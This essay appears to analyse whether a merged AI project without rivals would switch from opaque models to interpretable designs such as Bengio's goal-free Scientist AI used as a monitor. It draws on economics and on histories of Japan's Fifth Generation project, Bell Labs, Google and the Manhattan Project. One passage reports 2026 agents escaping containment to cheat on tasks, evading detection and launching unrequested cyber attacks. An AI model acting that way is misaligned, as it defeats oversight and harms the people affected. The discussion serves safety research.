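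This is a good answer for much of science, where the aim is to find out what is true. It is weaker for jobs like building a large program, where success depends on thousands of actions and an agent can learn from its own failures. The safety case does not apply to a Predictor that learns from the consequences of its own actions.

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to generate its own training examples, and they cite as a precedent AlphaGo, a program that surpassed human players at the board game Go by generating its own practice games. But AlphaGo was trained to win, so its success is better evidence that practice helps than that a system can do without goals. It also had the exact rules of the game, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have generally worked less well when a system has to learn the rules itself.

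In the earlier example, a project would reject a safer design that was less than about 92 per cent as useful as the opaque one. A research institute might think Scientist AI met that standard, but an organisation that wanted to automate most of its work would not. The project could make Scientist AI more useful by adding software that acts on its predictions, but the combined system would be an agent and would need a new safety case.

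### Whether it would arrive in time

LawZero is small compared with the companies it hopes to influence. When it launched, TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it had $30 million in funding and more than a dozen researchers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, puts its funding at $40 million and reports that it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Both sums are less than ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI.

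Bengio told The Guardian that he aimed to use this money to demonstrate the method, and then to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. He wants that scale because he thinks a monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. A successful demonstration in 2027 would therefore start a much larger project, and commercial agents would keep improving during it.

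The 2025 plan tries to deal with this on two timescales. In the short term, researchers would adapt an existing language model to estimate whether an agent's actions are dangerous. In the long term, they would train Scientist AI from scratch. But the safety case covers only a Predictor trained from scratch, because an existing language model may already have picked up human goals. The version that could be ready soon would therefore lack the main argument for its safety, though Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments on an adapted model could show whether their training method helps.

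A project without rivals would have more time to train the full version, but it would still need a reason to spend several years doing so when an adapted model was already working.

### Who would want a system without goals

A public science body is the most natural user of Scientist AI. It wants explanations and predictions, has people to carry out experiments, and could publish the system's theories for other scientists to criticise. If it wanted AI to run its laboratories, it would also need agents, perhaps narrow ones that Scientist AI could supervise.

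A regulator might want Scientist AI to monitor other systems, which is also LawZero's first planned use for it. Incidents from 2026 have strengthened the case for such a monitor. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. A regulator would also tolerate more false alarms than a developer, because it would not lose the blocked work. However, a monitor is only useful if someone is still building agents, so Scientist AI would add a system without goals to the existing design rather than replace it.

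A developer might also accept a monitor. A project without competitors could tolerate the lost usefulness more easily than a company with rivals, as it could when keeping a model's reasoning readable.

An army could use forecasts, but it also wants systems that act. It could turn Scientist AI into one by asking which action was most likely to achieve an objective, carrying out that action, feeding back the result and asking again. The network would still have no goals of its own, but the whole system would pursue the army's. Bengio and colleagues warn that people might do this for military or economic purposes. They rely on guardrails, security measures and law to prevent it. In a state project, the government that wanted such a system might also control all three safeguards.

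## What a newly consolidated project inherits

If a government merged the leading AI companies tomorrow, the new project would inherit working opaque models, the data centres, code and data used to build them, and the people who know how to use all of this. The switching cost k in the earlier inequality is what the project would give up by moving to another design. It depends on the new design, because some interpretable designs would reuse almost everything and others very little.

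### What an interpretable design could reuse

The data centres are probably the most expensive item, given the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have announced for them. Their buildings, power lines and cooling would serve any kind of computing, but their chips are more specialised. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on how American allies could build their own advanced AI, mentions that Elon Musk's xAI is renting out computing power to its rival Anthropic. Companies can share chips this easily because they all train much the same kind of network. A network with a concept module like Steerling's could use the same chips with little waste, but a sparse network would use them badly.

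The trained models would be harder to convert, because sparse models and the full version of Scientist AI both have to be trained from scratch. The old models could still help build their replacements by labelling data, writing software and suggesting specifications. The project would probably also keep them running for existing users, so it would pay for two systems for some years.

Much of the code would carry over, such as the programs that load data, detect faults and divide work between machines. The code closest to the chips would not, because programmers tune it so finely to one type of chip that it can lose much of its efficiency on another (Hooker, 2020, *The Hardware Lottery*).

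The text the companies have collected would be useful for any language model, but the project would have to label it with concepts for a design like Steerling's, or sort it into facts and claims for Scientist AI. People's ratings of chatbot answers would be less useful to a system that only outputs probabilities.

The staff could move to a sparse network or a concept module without learning a new profession. Moving to formal proof would be a bigger change and would make many people's most valuable skills much less useful. The project's leaders would probably have to ask these people whether a new design was worth trying. Contracting the work to existing laboratories would not change who gives that advice.

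Benchmarks, the field's standard tests of progress, would also favour the old design. The tests on which Steerling fell behind other models score only correct answers, not explanations. A project could add a score for interpretability, but researchers do not yet agree on how strict it should be. Until they do, it will be easier to measure what an interpretable design loses in accuracy than what it gains in interpretability.

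### Money already spent and costs still to come

The purchase price of the chips is a sunk cost, which the project cannot recover, so it should not affect the decision. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* gives the usual economic rule that a firm will keep an old technology as long as running it costs less than buying and running the new one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the old machines cost $3 billion a year to run. New ones that did the same work would cost $2 billion a year to run and another $2 billion a year to buy. The project should keep the old machines unless it values the extra safety of the new ones at more than $1 billion a year. The original price of the old machines doesn't affect this choice.

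Old equipment can still be a good reason for the project to keep its current design, because it saves buying something else. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, saved money by putting a new collider in a tunnel it already owned. The cost of new chips would matter least if the project switched when its old ones needed replacing anyway. Switching would also mean retraining staff, rewriting code, labelling data and doing without better models in the meantime.

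Renting out the old chips would also reduce the cost of switching. A company can do this today, as xAI has. A project that had absorbed every other developer would have no domestic customers who wanted to train large opaque models, so it would have to find other customers or leave chips idle. In this respect, switching might cost a monopoly more than it would cost a company with competitors.

### How an early lead can become permanent

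Many technologies improve as more people adopt them, because users find the faults and engineers learn how to fix them. Economists call this increasing returns. Brian Arthur showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) how it can lock an industry into a technology that is worse in the long run.

Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a numerical example from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The first user gets a value of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B becomes better after 30 adoptions. The table below assumes that each adoption adds 0.1 to the value of A or 0.3 to the value of B, which gives the same crossover. Here A is the opaque design, B is the interpretable one, and each adoption is one developer building one model.

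| Earlier models of the same design | Value of the next opaque model | Value of the next interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 99 | 19.9 | 33.7 |

The first developer chooses the opaque design because it returns 10, while the interpretable design returns 4. For the second developer, the opaque design returns 10.1 and the interpretable design still returns 4, because nobody has built an interpretable model yet. Once there are 50 opaque models, the returns are 15 and 4. Each developer makes the best choice available, but 100 of them get a total of 1,495. They would have gotten 1,885 if all of them had chosen the interpretable design.

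A subsidy of just over 6 would have changed the first developer's choice. The fifty-first would need more than 11, which is why Arthur thinks small subsidies do little once a technology has a large lead. He also thinks the lead can begin by chance. In his 1983 model, some users prefer A and others prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If enough users who prefer A happen to arrive first, A improves so much that even those who would have preferred B choose A.

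Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this trap requires ignorance or a failure to coordinate. Someone who owned technology B and knew the figures could pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. A lone AI project would be in a similar position, since it would bear the losses on its early interpretable models and get the gains from later ones. If it started from nothing and did not mind waiting, it would choose the interpretable design as long as it expected to build more than 61 models.

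A merged project would inherit its laboratories' experience. If they had already built 50 opaque models, the next one would be worth 15, while the project's first interpretable model would still be worth 4. The project would have to expect to build more than 111 further models for switching to be worthwhile. The difference between 61 and 111 comes from real experience that the project would lose by switching, so counting it is not a sunk-cost mistake. A single owner would solve the coordination problem, but switching would still mean losing that experience.

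The owner also needs to know the figures in the table, and nobody knows them for interpretable AI. Arthur suggests that a central authority could fund work on promising but less popular technologies, but he adds that their eventual benefits are hard to judge and that exploring many of them is expensive. A project without rivals could afford more of this exploration than a company can, though it might spend years on designs that never overtook the opaque one.

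A technology's popularity does not show that it won by accident. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the common belief that the VHS video format beat a better one, Betamax. They found that the two were technically similar, except that VHS's larger cassette recorded for longer, which buyers wanted. Early orders seem to have helped one type of nuclear reactor become the standard, but large neural networks may be popular because they are better at what customers pay for.

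### The hardware lottery

Neural networks did benefit from one lucky accident, the development of graphics chips for video games. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She dates the main method for training deep networks to 1963, but the processors of the following decades were too slow at the arithmetic it needs. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics chips could do many such calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

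Those chips now put other designs at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition method meant to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of their parts better than standard networks do. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that if chip designers concentrate on transformers, the networks behind today's leading chatbots, researchers may neglect text diffusion, which is related to the fill-in-the-blanks method that Steerling uses.

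A merged project could pay to develop chips that suit a different design. In 2020 Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, which even after several years of rising prices would be tiny compared with the cost of the data centres. The bigger obstacle is time, because development takes two to three years and the patient lone project in the earlier example would accept a delay of only 1.7 years. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available. A project that did this would lose less time, and its demand would give manufacturers a reason to make the chips.

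However, better chips would not remove every design's disadvantage. Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to handle sparse networks better, but Gao and colleagues doubt that even specially designed chips would make sparse networks as efficient as dense ones. The hardware lottery can explain part of the difference in efficiency, but some of it seems to come from sparsity itself.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

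In 1982 the Japanese government did the opposite, choosing a readable way of programming and then building computers to run it. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry had spent three years and well over 100 committee meetings planning what it called the Fifth Generation of computers, according to a participant's account in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993). The ministry wanted a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. It also wanted Japan to contribute original research after years of catching up with foreign computer technology.

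The project chose logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. For example, a program might contain the facts "Aiko is a parent of Ken" and "Ken is a parent of Yui", and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The computer can conclude that Aiko is Yui's grandparent and show which facts and rule it used. People can therefore check the facts and rules in a logic program as well as its output, although a program with many thousands of rules is hard to follow as a whole.

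The project started with Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, but found it unsuitable for running on many processors at once. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that the researchers moved to languages with "committed choice", in which the computer follows the first rule whose conditions hold and ignores the others. Their language, KL1, was therefore less faithful to logic. The project had chosen its paradigm before its hardware, but it still changed the paradigm to suit the machine.

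MITI spent about 54 billion yen on the Fifth Generation project over 11 years, one more than planned. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives this as $417 million and says the project employed around 100 young engineers. Without adjusting for inflation, that sum is well under 1 per cent of the spending companies have announced for AI data centres.

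The project kept most of its technical promises. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, by ICOT, the institute that ran it, lists parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system, and programs for legal reasoning and genetics. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, who openly sympathised with the project, confirmed in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that it had reached the lower end of its speed target. He called it an outstanding scientific success but put its economic impact at close to zero. A New York Times story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reported that the project had not produced the technology Japan's computer industry wanted.

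One explanation is that ordinary computers improved so quickly that special ones had little advantage by the time they were ready, a possibility Bibel also raised. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had helped inspire the move away from Prolog, attended the project's final evaluation, where speakers agreed that the project's software had less influence because it ran only on the project's own machines. Some called the heavy investment in hardware a mistake. The government then paid for a two-year follow-on project to move the software to ordinary computers.

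Another explanation is that logic programming itself was at fault. Carl Hewitt, who favoured a rival approach, argued in *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) that logic programs were long-winded, hard to organise and slow. Bibel, by contrast, thought logic had made software much quicker to write. Shapiro thought the project had shown that logic programming was practical but not that it was better than the alternatives, partly because the project's researchers had invented applications themselves instead of working with people who needed them.

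A third response is that critics used the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, say that the project aimed to do basic research for the whole world, never to make Japanese industry more competitive. This is only partly convincing, since Shapiro and other supporters had expected commercial uses to be well under way after ten years. But the project did produce lasting benefits. Odagiri et al. (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, consider the spread of knowledge the most important, but doubt that the project is a model for others.

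If the machines were mainly to blame, a modern project could avoid the problem by choosing an interpretable design that runs on existing chips, but if the language was to blame, readability had a drawback that no hardware could remove. The evidence fits a mixture of both causes. The machines clearly limited who could use the software, but Hooker says that AI researchers strongly favoured Prolog and a similar language, LISP, only until the mid-1990s. The loss of interest was therefore not limited to the project's unusual computers.

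The Fifth Generation project shows that a government can choose a readable approach to AI and fund it for a decade. But it had much less to give up than a merged AI project would today. Most AI researchers in 1982 used explicit rules, and neural networks did not yet work well enough to be a serious alternative. The project also had rivals, since Japan wanted the prestige of being ahead of the United States in a major technology. It is stronger evidence that states can finance an unusual design than that they would abandon a successful opaque design for one.

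### Why a newcomer might choose the same design

Leicht argues that a country that wants its own advanced AI must "compete on what we know to work". He was writing after the American government temporarily shut down Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in 2026. He fears that allies who rely on American AI could lose access at any time, and imagines the European Union, Canada and Australia building their own. He dismisses the EU's funding of more speculative research because he expects its first results only after the United States has deployed superintelligence.

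Leicht's argument explicitly assumes that the most advanced AI will bring a decisive advantage and that the United States will remain unreliable. He says these assumptions could fail, for example if the current paradigm stalls and another catches up. He also invites sceptics to read the plan as a demonstration that the idea is unrealistic.

His coalition would have neither a leading AI company nor enough computing power to train a leading model, so sunk costs could not explain its choice. It would choose the opaque design because others have shown that the design works and a foreign rival is already ahead. Any project in that position would have the same reason, whatever it inherited. In the 1980s, Japan instead tried to overtake the leaders with a new kind of computer, but the existing kind improved faster than Japan expected.

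The argument is much weaker for a project with no foreign rival, because such a project could give speculative research the time it needs. The outcome would still be uncertain, though, and a minister who approved a new design would have no working examples to point to, whereas there are many for large neural networks.

### What a merger would free

A merger would also remove duplicated work. Suppose three companies each have 100 units of computing power and use 50 of them to develop their own next model. Together they could develop one model at the same pace with 50 units, freeing 100 units for other designs. They could also combine their interpretability teams, which now work separately on similar problems.

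This would be enough to test several designs properly, including by running the matched comparison that Steerling still lacks. It would not be enough to build the designs that need the most computing power. A sparse network would need at least 100 times as much as one company had before, and the project would have only three times as much even if it used all 150 units. The project's leaders might also prefer to use the extra units to build a larger opaque model or make the existing one safer. xAI rented its spare computing power to another developer of opaque models.

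Of everything the project inherits, its AI systems could help most with a switch to interpretable designs. AI systems now write most of the leading laboratories' code, and they could rewrite software for new chips, label data and run experiments on unfamiliar designs. Moving the Fifth Generation software to ordinary computers took two years, and AI could probably do similar work much faster today. But AI also speeds up work on opaque models, so it may not make switching more attractive.

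The earlier inequality suggests that this depends on whether the project has rivals. If AI doubles the speed of all research, an interpretable design that would have taken 3 years longer than the opaque one now takes 1.5 years longer. The patient project without rivals will wait up to 1.7 years, so it would reject this design before the speed-up and accept it afterwards. But if AI also doubles a rival's yearly chance of winning, from 15 to 30 per cent, the longest delay that a competing project would accept falls from 5 months to about 3, which would cancel most of the benefit of faster research.

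AI systems that do research may also be less helpful with a new design than with the old one, because they have learned from a vast amount of published work on ordinary neural networks and very little on the alternatives. People would have to check the systems' work, for instance by judging whether a concept's label matched what the concept did in the network.

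## What a company without rivals would choose

A company that had absorbed all its competitors would also take over their customers. A new model would be worth less to it than to an outsider, because most of the buyers would already be paying it for the old one. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument about invention in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

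### Why a monopoly gains less from something new

Suppose a monopoly earns 100 from its current model and would earn 120 from a better one. It would gain only 20, because the new profits replace the old ones. A newcomer that took the whole market with the better model would gain 120. If the model cost 30 to develop, the newcomer would build it and the monopoly would not. Economists call this the replacement effect.

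The example exaggerates the gap because it assumes that the newcomer can charge as if the old model no longer existed. In Arrow's own model, the invention is a cheaper way to make something, and competing firms can keep using the old method. Suppose the number of units sold is A minus the price, and each unit costs c to make. A monopoly then earns (A − c)²/4, which is 100 when A − c is 20. An invention has to cut the unit cost by about 1.9 to raise this to 120, a gain of 20. A competitive industry sells 20 units at cost, and the inventor can charge it at most 1.9 a unit, or about 38 in all, which is still nearly twice the monopoly's gain.

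The replacement effect gives a monopoly less reason to rush out its next opaque model, but also less reason to switch to an interpretable design. Suppose its current model earns 100, the next opaque model would earn 120, and an interpretable one would earn 112. Either new model would replace the current one, so the monopoly would gain only 20 from the opaque model or 12 from the interpretable one. It therefore prefers the opaque model, but if either would cost 25 to develop, it builds neither. The replacement effect slows the monopoly down without changing which design it prefers. Switching to the interpretable design also has the added cost of leaving behind the monopoly's present equipment and skills.

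Arrow saw one possible advantage in monopoly. Competitors can copy a company's discoveries or hire the people who made them, so a company rarely captures the full value of its research. This discourages basic research most of all. A monopoly loses less of that value. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of later work, finds that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate if the innovator gets exclusive rights, and generally weakens it if others can use the invention too. Others can use much of the research on interpretability, since the leading laboratories publish it. A monopoly might therefore pay for more of this research than a company in a race would, even if it never changed the design of its product.

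### The threat of a newcomer

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopoly will innovate to keep others out. Suppose the old company earns 120 if it develops the better model first. If a newcomer develops it first, the old company earns 40 and the newcomer earns 50, which is less than 120 in total because they compete on price. The old company therefore gains 80 by getting there first, while the newcomer gains only 50, so the old company will outspend the newcomer.

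Arrow's result and this one describe different monopolies. Arrow assumed that only the monopoly could invent, and he considered a company that newcomers could challenge to be closer to a competitive one. An AI company that had bought all its rivals but could not prevent new start-ups would be like the monopoly in Gilbert and Newbery's model, and much of the pressure to hurry would return. It might not need to hurry all the time, though, because according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny lead lets the leading firm in such models behave like a monopoly and still shut its rival out.

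Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on research reliably producing the invention. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* points out that they gave only an informal argument that it also holds when success is uncertain, and research on new AI designs is very uncertain. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, adds that if companies can sell their patents, a newcomer that is better at the research will win the race. A start-up with a good interpretable design might therefore develop it first and sell it to the monopoly. The monopoly would gain even if it never used the design, because the purchase would remove a threat. In slides on antitrust policy, Gilbert (2021) weighed the replacement effect against pre-emption and concluded that monopoly probably harms innovation.

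New products that sell alongside old ones are an exception. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopoly that sells both with a newcomer competing against the old product. In one model, the monopoly has more to gain from the new product than the newcomer does exactly when the new product is better than the old one. This might favour an interpretable AI model, but only if customers think being able to inspect a model makes it better.

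### Which customers the monopoly listens to

Suppose a monopoly sells its model to 90 ordinary users and 10 hospitals for $20 a month, the most that any of them would pay for it. Making the model interpretable would cost $3 per customer, or $300 in total. The change would be worth $1 to each ordinary user and $50 to each hospital, or $590 in total. But if the company charges everyone the same price, it can raise that price by only $1 without losing the ordinary users. It would collect an extra $100 and spend $300, so it keeps the opaque model. Selling only to the hospitals would bring in far less.

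Spence (1975) argued in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* that a monopoly sets quality to suit the marginal buyer, who is close to leaving, because the price does not show how much its more committed customers value quality. The marginal buyer may not be the one who wants interpretability.

The opposite can also happen. If ordinary users relied on AI so heavily that they would pay more for it anyway, while hospitals were hesitating to use it at all, the company would have good reason to satisfy the hospitals. Lambertini (1998) explains in *Does Monopoly Undersupply Product Quality?* that a monopoly's quality may be too low, too high or exactly right. Ellison (2022) notes in the lecture slides *Monopoly* that it is right when all buyers are alike. However, "right" here considers only the buyers, and a catastrophe would harm many other people.

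The company could also sell the hospitals a separate interpretable version for up to $50 more. This would be easy if interpretability required only a small module like Steerling's, but a sparse network would need its own training run. Lambertini describes a common finding that a monopoly selling several versions gives its most demanding customers the quality they want and everyone else too little. Hospitals might then have a model they could inspect while the public used an opaque one.

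Sometimes the law makes customers more demanding. American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and this has led the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax to work on AI that produces clearer reasons, according to *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022). A monopoly would have to meet the same requirement. But these reasons explain a single output, and a company might produce them with post-hoc methods without changing the network.

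Mohammadi and colleagues also show how competition can encourage explanations. In their model of two firms, offering different kinds of explanation helps the firms avoid a price war. A monopoly has no price war to avoid, so it would lack this motive. The model assumes that explanations cost nothing to provide, which makes it more relevant to post-hoc methods than to an expensive new design.

### Pressures that would remain

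Liability would give a monopoly some reason to care about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the loss. The provider can charge the agencies more for a safer model, but it has to bargain over the fee and gets only part of the gain, so it may invest too little in safety. The competing agencies generally invest more than would be best for the industry's profits. The analysis is similar if the provider is liable.

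Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, where liability is a weaker deterrent because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company worth 100 has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage of 10,000, the expected damage is 100 but the company's expected loss is at most 1. Even for smaller accidents, extra testing might be a cheaper precaution than a new design.

The effect of reputation is harder to judge. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says that releasing risky models can lose a company its users' trust. It also says that companies protected by their dominance may take more risks, though the evidence for this is mixed. O'Grady and Scott Morton (2025), in *Digital Platform Safety and the Problem of Variable Costs*, expect dominant companies to neglect safety because unhappy users have nowhere else to go. They point out that people would buy Pepsi if Coca-Cola stopped testing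 its drinks, whereas Meta could end third-party fact-checking without fearing a similar loss. They also think Meta wanted to please the new American administration, so market power may better explain why Meta could make the change than why it wanted to.

Their argument is strongest for safety measures that require ongoing human labor, such as content moderation. A concept module is mostly a one-time expense, so a monopoly would save less by leaving it out. But a sparse network costs more every time someone uses it.

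A monopoly would also want to know when its product was wrong. In the 1990s, researchers trained a neural network to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital, and it learned that those with asthma were at lower risk. Patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Mohammadi and colleagues use the case to show that finding such a mistake can require interpreting the model. But finding it only requires inspecting the parts that cause trouble, which is also what much post-hoc research tries to do.

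Investors, however, would push a company without rivals towards more capable models. In an April 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company had raised its yearly capital spending from $30 billion to about $180 billion. The interviewer recalled that a year earlier many investors had thought Google's search business was finished. A monopoly's shareholders wouldn't have that fear, but they would still expect a return on the data centres. With no competitors to take customers from, the company would have to charge more or find new uses for its models. More capable models would help with both.

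Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to avoid interpretable designs than it first appears. Companies say that explanations could help others copy or attack their models, but Mohammadi and colleagues knew of no documented case in which explanations had made an attack possible. A secure monopoly would have little to fear from copying, and one worried about newcomers could inspect its models without publishing what it found.

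### The Bell System

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network for much of the twentieth century. Regulators set prices that covered its costs and allowed it a profit, so its revenue was secure. It had a reputation for reliable service, and its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor, which fits Arrow's point that a monopoly can afford basic research.

The company was much less keen on some inventions that affected its main business. In the 1930s, a Bell Labs engineer named Hickman built an answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T then ordered the laboratory to stop all research on the technology, as Communications of the ACM recounts, and answering machines did not become widely available in America until the 1980s. Executives objected that callers would lose their sense of privacy, according to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*. Smithsonian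 Magazine quotes a related worry that people would use the telephone much less if they thought they might be recorded. Gizmodo quotes the historian Mark Clark, who discovered Hickman's work in the company's archives in the 1990s and concluded that senior managers had hidden it.

This is a clear example of the replacement effect, because the company expected the invention to reduce its existing earnings. An AI monopoly might shelve an interpretable design for the same reason, for example if the design revealed faults that put customers off.

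Bell's reliability, however, is weak evidence about whether a company without rivals would choose interpretable designs. A telephone exchange can work very well even if nobody outside the company can check it. Bell's engineers also designed their equipment part by part, so they never had to choose between a system they understood and a more capable one they did not.

Regulation may also explain some of the reliability. A company that is allowed to earn a fixed percentage on its equipment has little reason to economise on it, and Spence suggests that this kind of regulation may have advantages when a monopoly also chooses quality. An AI monopoly under similar rules might accept an interpretable design that needed more chips, because it could pass the cost on to its customers and earn a return on the chips.

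### Google before ChatGPT

Google is a closer comparison because it dominated a market while building large neural networks. Its researchers invented the transformer, and according to Pichai, the company immediately used transformers in search, where they produced some of the biggest quality improvements of that period.

Google was slower to release a chatbot. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes how Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer developed one, first called Meena and later LaMDA, and repeatedly asked to make it public. Managers refused, at least once because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two researchers left in 2021 to found their own company. Google let the public try a restricted version in 2022. But The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that in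 December of that year, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pichai and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, were still citing "reputational risk" as a reason to be careful.

Pichai now says the version he saw was too toxic to release. Employees told Fox Business that executives also worried about search advertising, which brought in most of the parent company's $283 billion in revenue. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* gives another commercial reason, that people who get a direct answer have less need to click around the web.

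These explanations are compatible. Suppose releasing a chatbot has a 70 per cent chance of raising a company's earnings from 100 to 120 and a 30 per cent chance of causing a scandal that cuts them to 40. Releasing it is worth 96 on average, so the company waits. A newcomer with no earnings to lose would release one. If the newcomer's chatbot would then reduce the established company's earnings to 80, waiting would no longer be the better choice.

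Google changed course quickly after ChatGPT appeared, announcing its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later, in February 2023. It said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, and accuracy was still a problem. Google's earlier caution therefore seems to have depended at least partly on having no serious competitor, which supports the view that rivalry makes companies hurry.

But while it was waiting, Google, a rich and cautious company with a dominant product, kept developing opaque networks. It improved LaMDA by giving it more data and computing power, the same method its competitors used. Today's interpretable language models did not exist then, so the case cannot show that Google would have rejected a good one.

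Google also faced competition. In Arrow's terms, it was closer to a competitive company than to a monopoly because newcomers could challenge it, as OpenAI did. Google's researchers competed for scientific recognition too. They published a paper on Meena in 2020, when OpenAI already had a similar model, and they could leave if Google held back their work. Researchers at a true monopoly would have fewer places to go, but they might still want recognition from other scientists, who judged language models mainly by what the models could do.

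Google's search engine is better evidence than the chatbot that companies can choose opaque designs without competitive pressure. Google was already well ahead in search when it adopted transformers, and it did so because they improved results on its own quality tests. A company with no competitors would probably still run such tests, and it would still choose the opaque design unless it also measured how well people could inspect its models.

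## Design choices in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, had no market, since the government was its only funder and customer. Its leaders still hurried because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first and wanted one before the war ended. They could choose among several ways of producing the explosive material and two ways of setting it off.

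### Several routes to the explosive

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its slightly lower weight. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, and chemists can extract it more easily because it is a different element from uranium.

Physicists had several ideas for separating uranium isotopes. Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. Electromagnetic separation uses magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the paths of the lighter atoms bend more. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards. Thermal diffusion places uranium between a hot surface and a cold one, and the lighter molecules collect near the hot one.

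According to the US Department of Energy, a review in May 1942 found that no method was clearly ahead and recommended pushing the first three methods and plutonium reactors towards full production. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the research, had asked for recommendations on every approach regardless of cost, according to the Nuclear Museum. His colleague James Conant, quoted in Lenfle (2011), *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, reasoned that the methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could easily put one six months or a year behind another. He warned that dropping some too early might mean "betting on the slower horse".

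Suppose each route independently had a 50 per cent chance of working in time. Two routes would give the project a 75 per cent chance of success, three 88 per cent and four 94 per cent. Each extra route helps less than the one before, and economists who studied military research in the 1950s concluded that there was little to gain beyond three or four. If one method was good and another was promising, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to build both, because time mattered more than money.

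Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, breaks down the project's spending, which came to about $1.8 billion by August 1945:

| Route | Share of spending | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 26% | Did the middle stage of uranium enrichment |
| Electromagnetic separation | 24% | Did the final stage |
| Thermal diffusion | 1% | Joined in 1944 to do the first stage |
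| Plutonium production plant | 20% | Supplied the material for the implosion bomb |
| Centrifuge | Not listed | Abandoned during the war |

At first the leaders treated the methods of enriching uranium as competitors. By the spring of 1944 all of them were behind schedule. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, then suggested thermal diffusion. The project had passed over this method because it could not enrich uranium to bomb grade, but it could partly enrich the uranium fed into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant, and by April 1945 the leaders knew that running the three methods in series gave the best results.

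The centrifuge is the most interesting of the methods the project abandoned. It had practical problems, and the American teams kept adjusting one basic design instead of rethinking it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, who were prisoners in the Soviet Union after the war, made a rotor that spun on the tip of a needle. Ord estimates that the eventual centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods, and he considers the improvements fairly minor. So the project spent half its budget on two methods that the neglected centrifuge would later outperform. A project that needed results within three years had good reason to prefer methods that already worked, but haste does not fully explain the mistake, since the British and Soviet programmes also gave up on centrifuges.

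An AI project with plenty of money and a deadline might likewise fund an interpretable design as a backup. But the Manhattan Project judged its routes by how soon they could deliver enough material. An AI project that used the same standard would probably drop an interpretable design that was still in its early stages, as the Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge.

### The gun and the implosion bomb

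A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, because in a smaller amount too many neutrons escape before they can split another atom. A bomb therefore has to bring its material together suddenly. The gun design fires one piece of uranium or plutonium down a barrel into another. The implosion design surrounds a ball of plutonium with explosives that squeeze it from every side at once.

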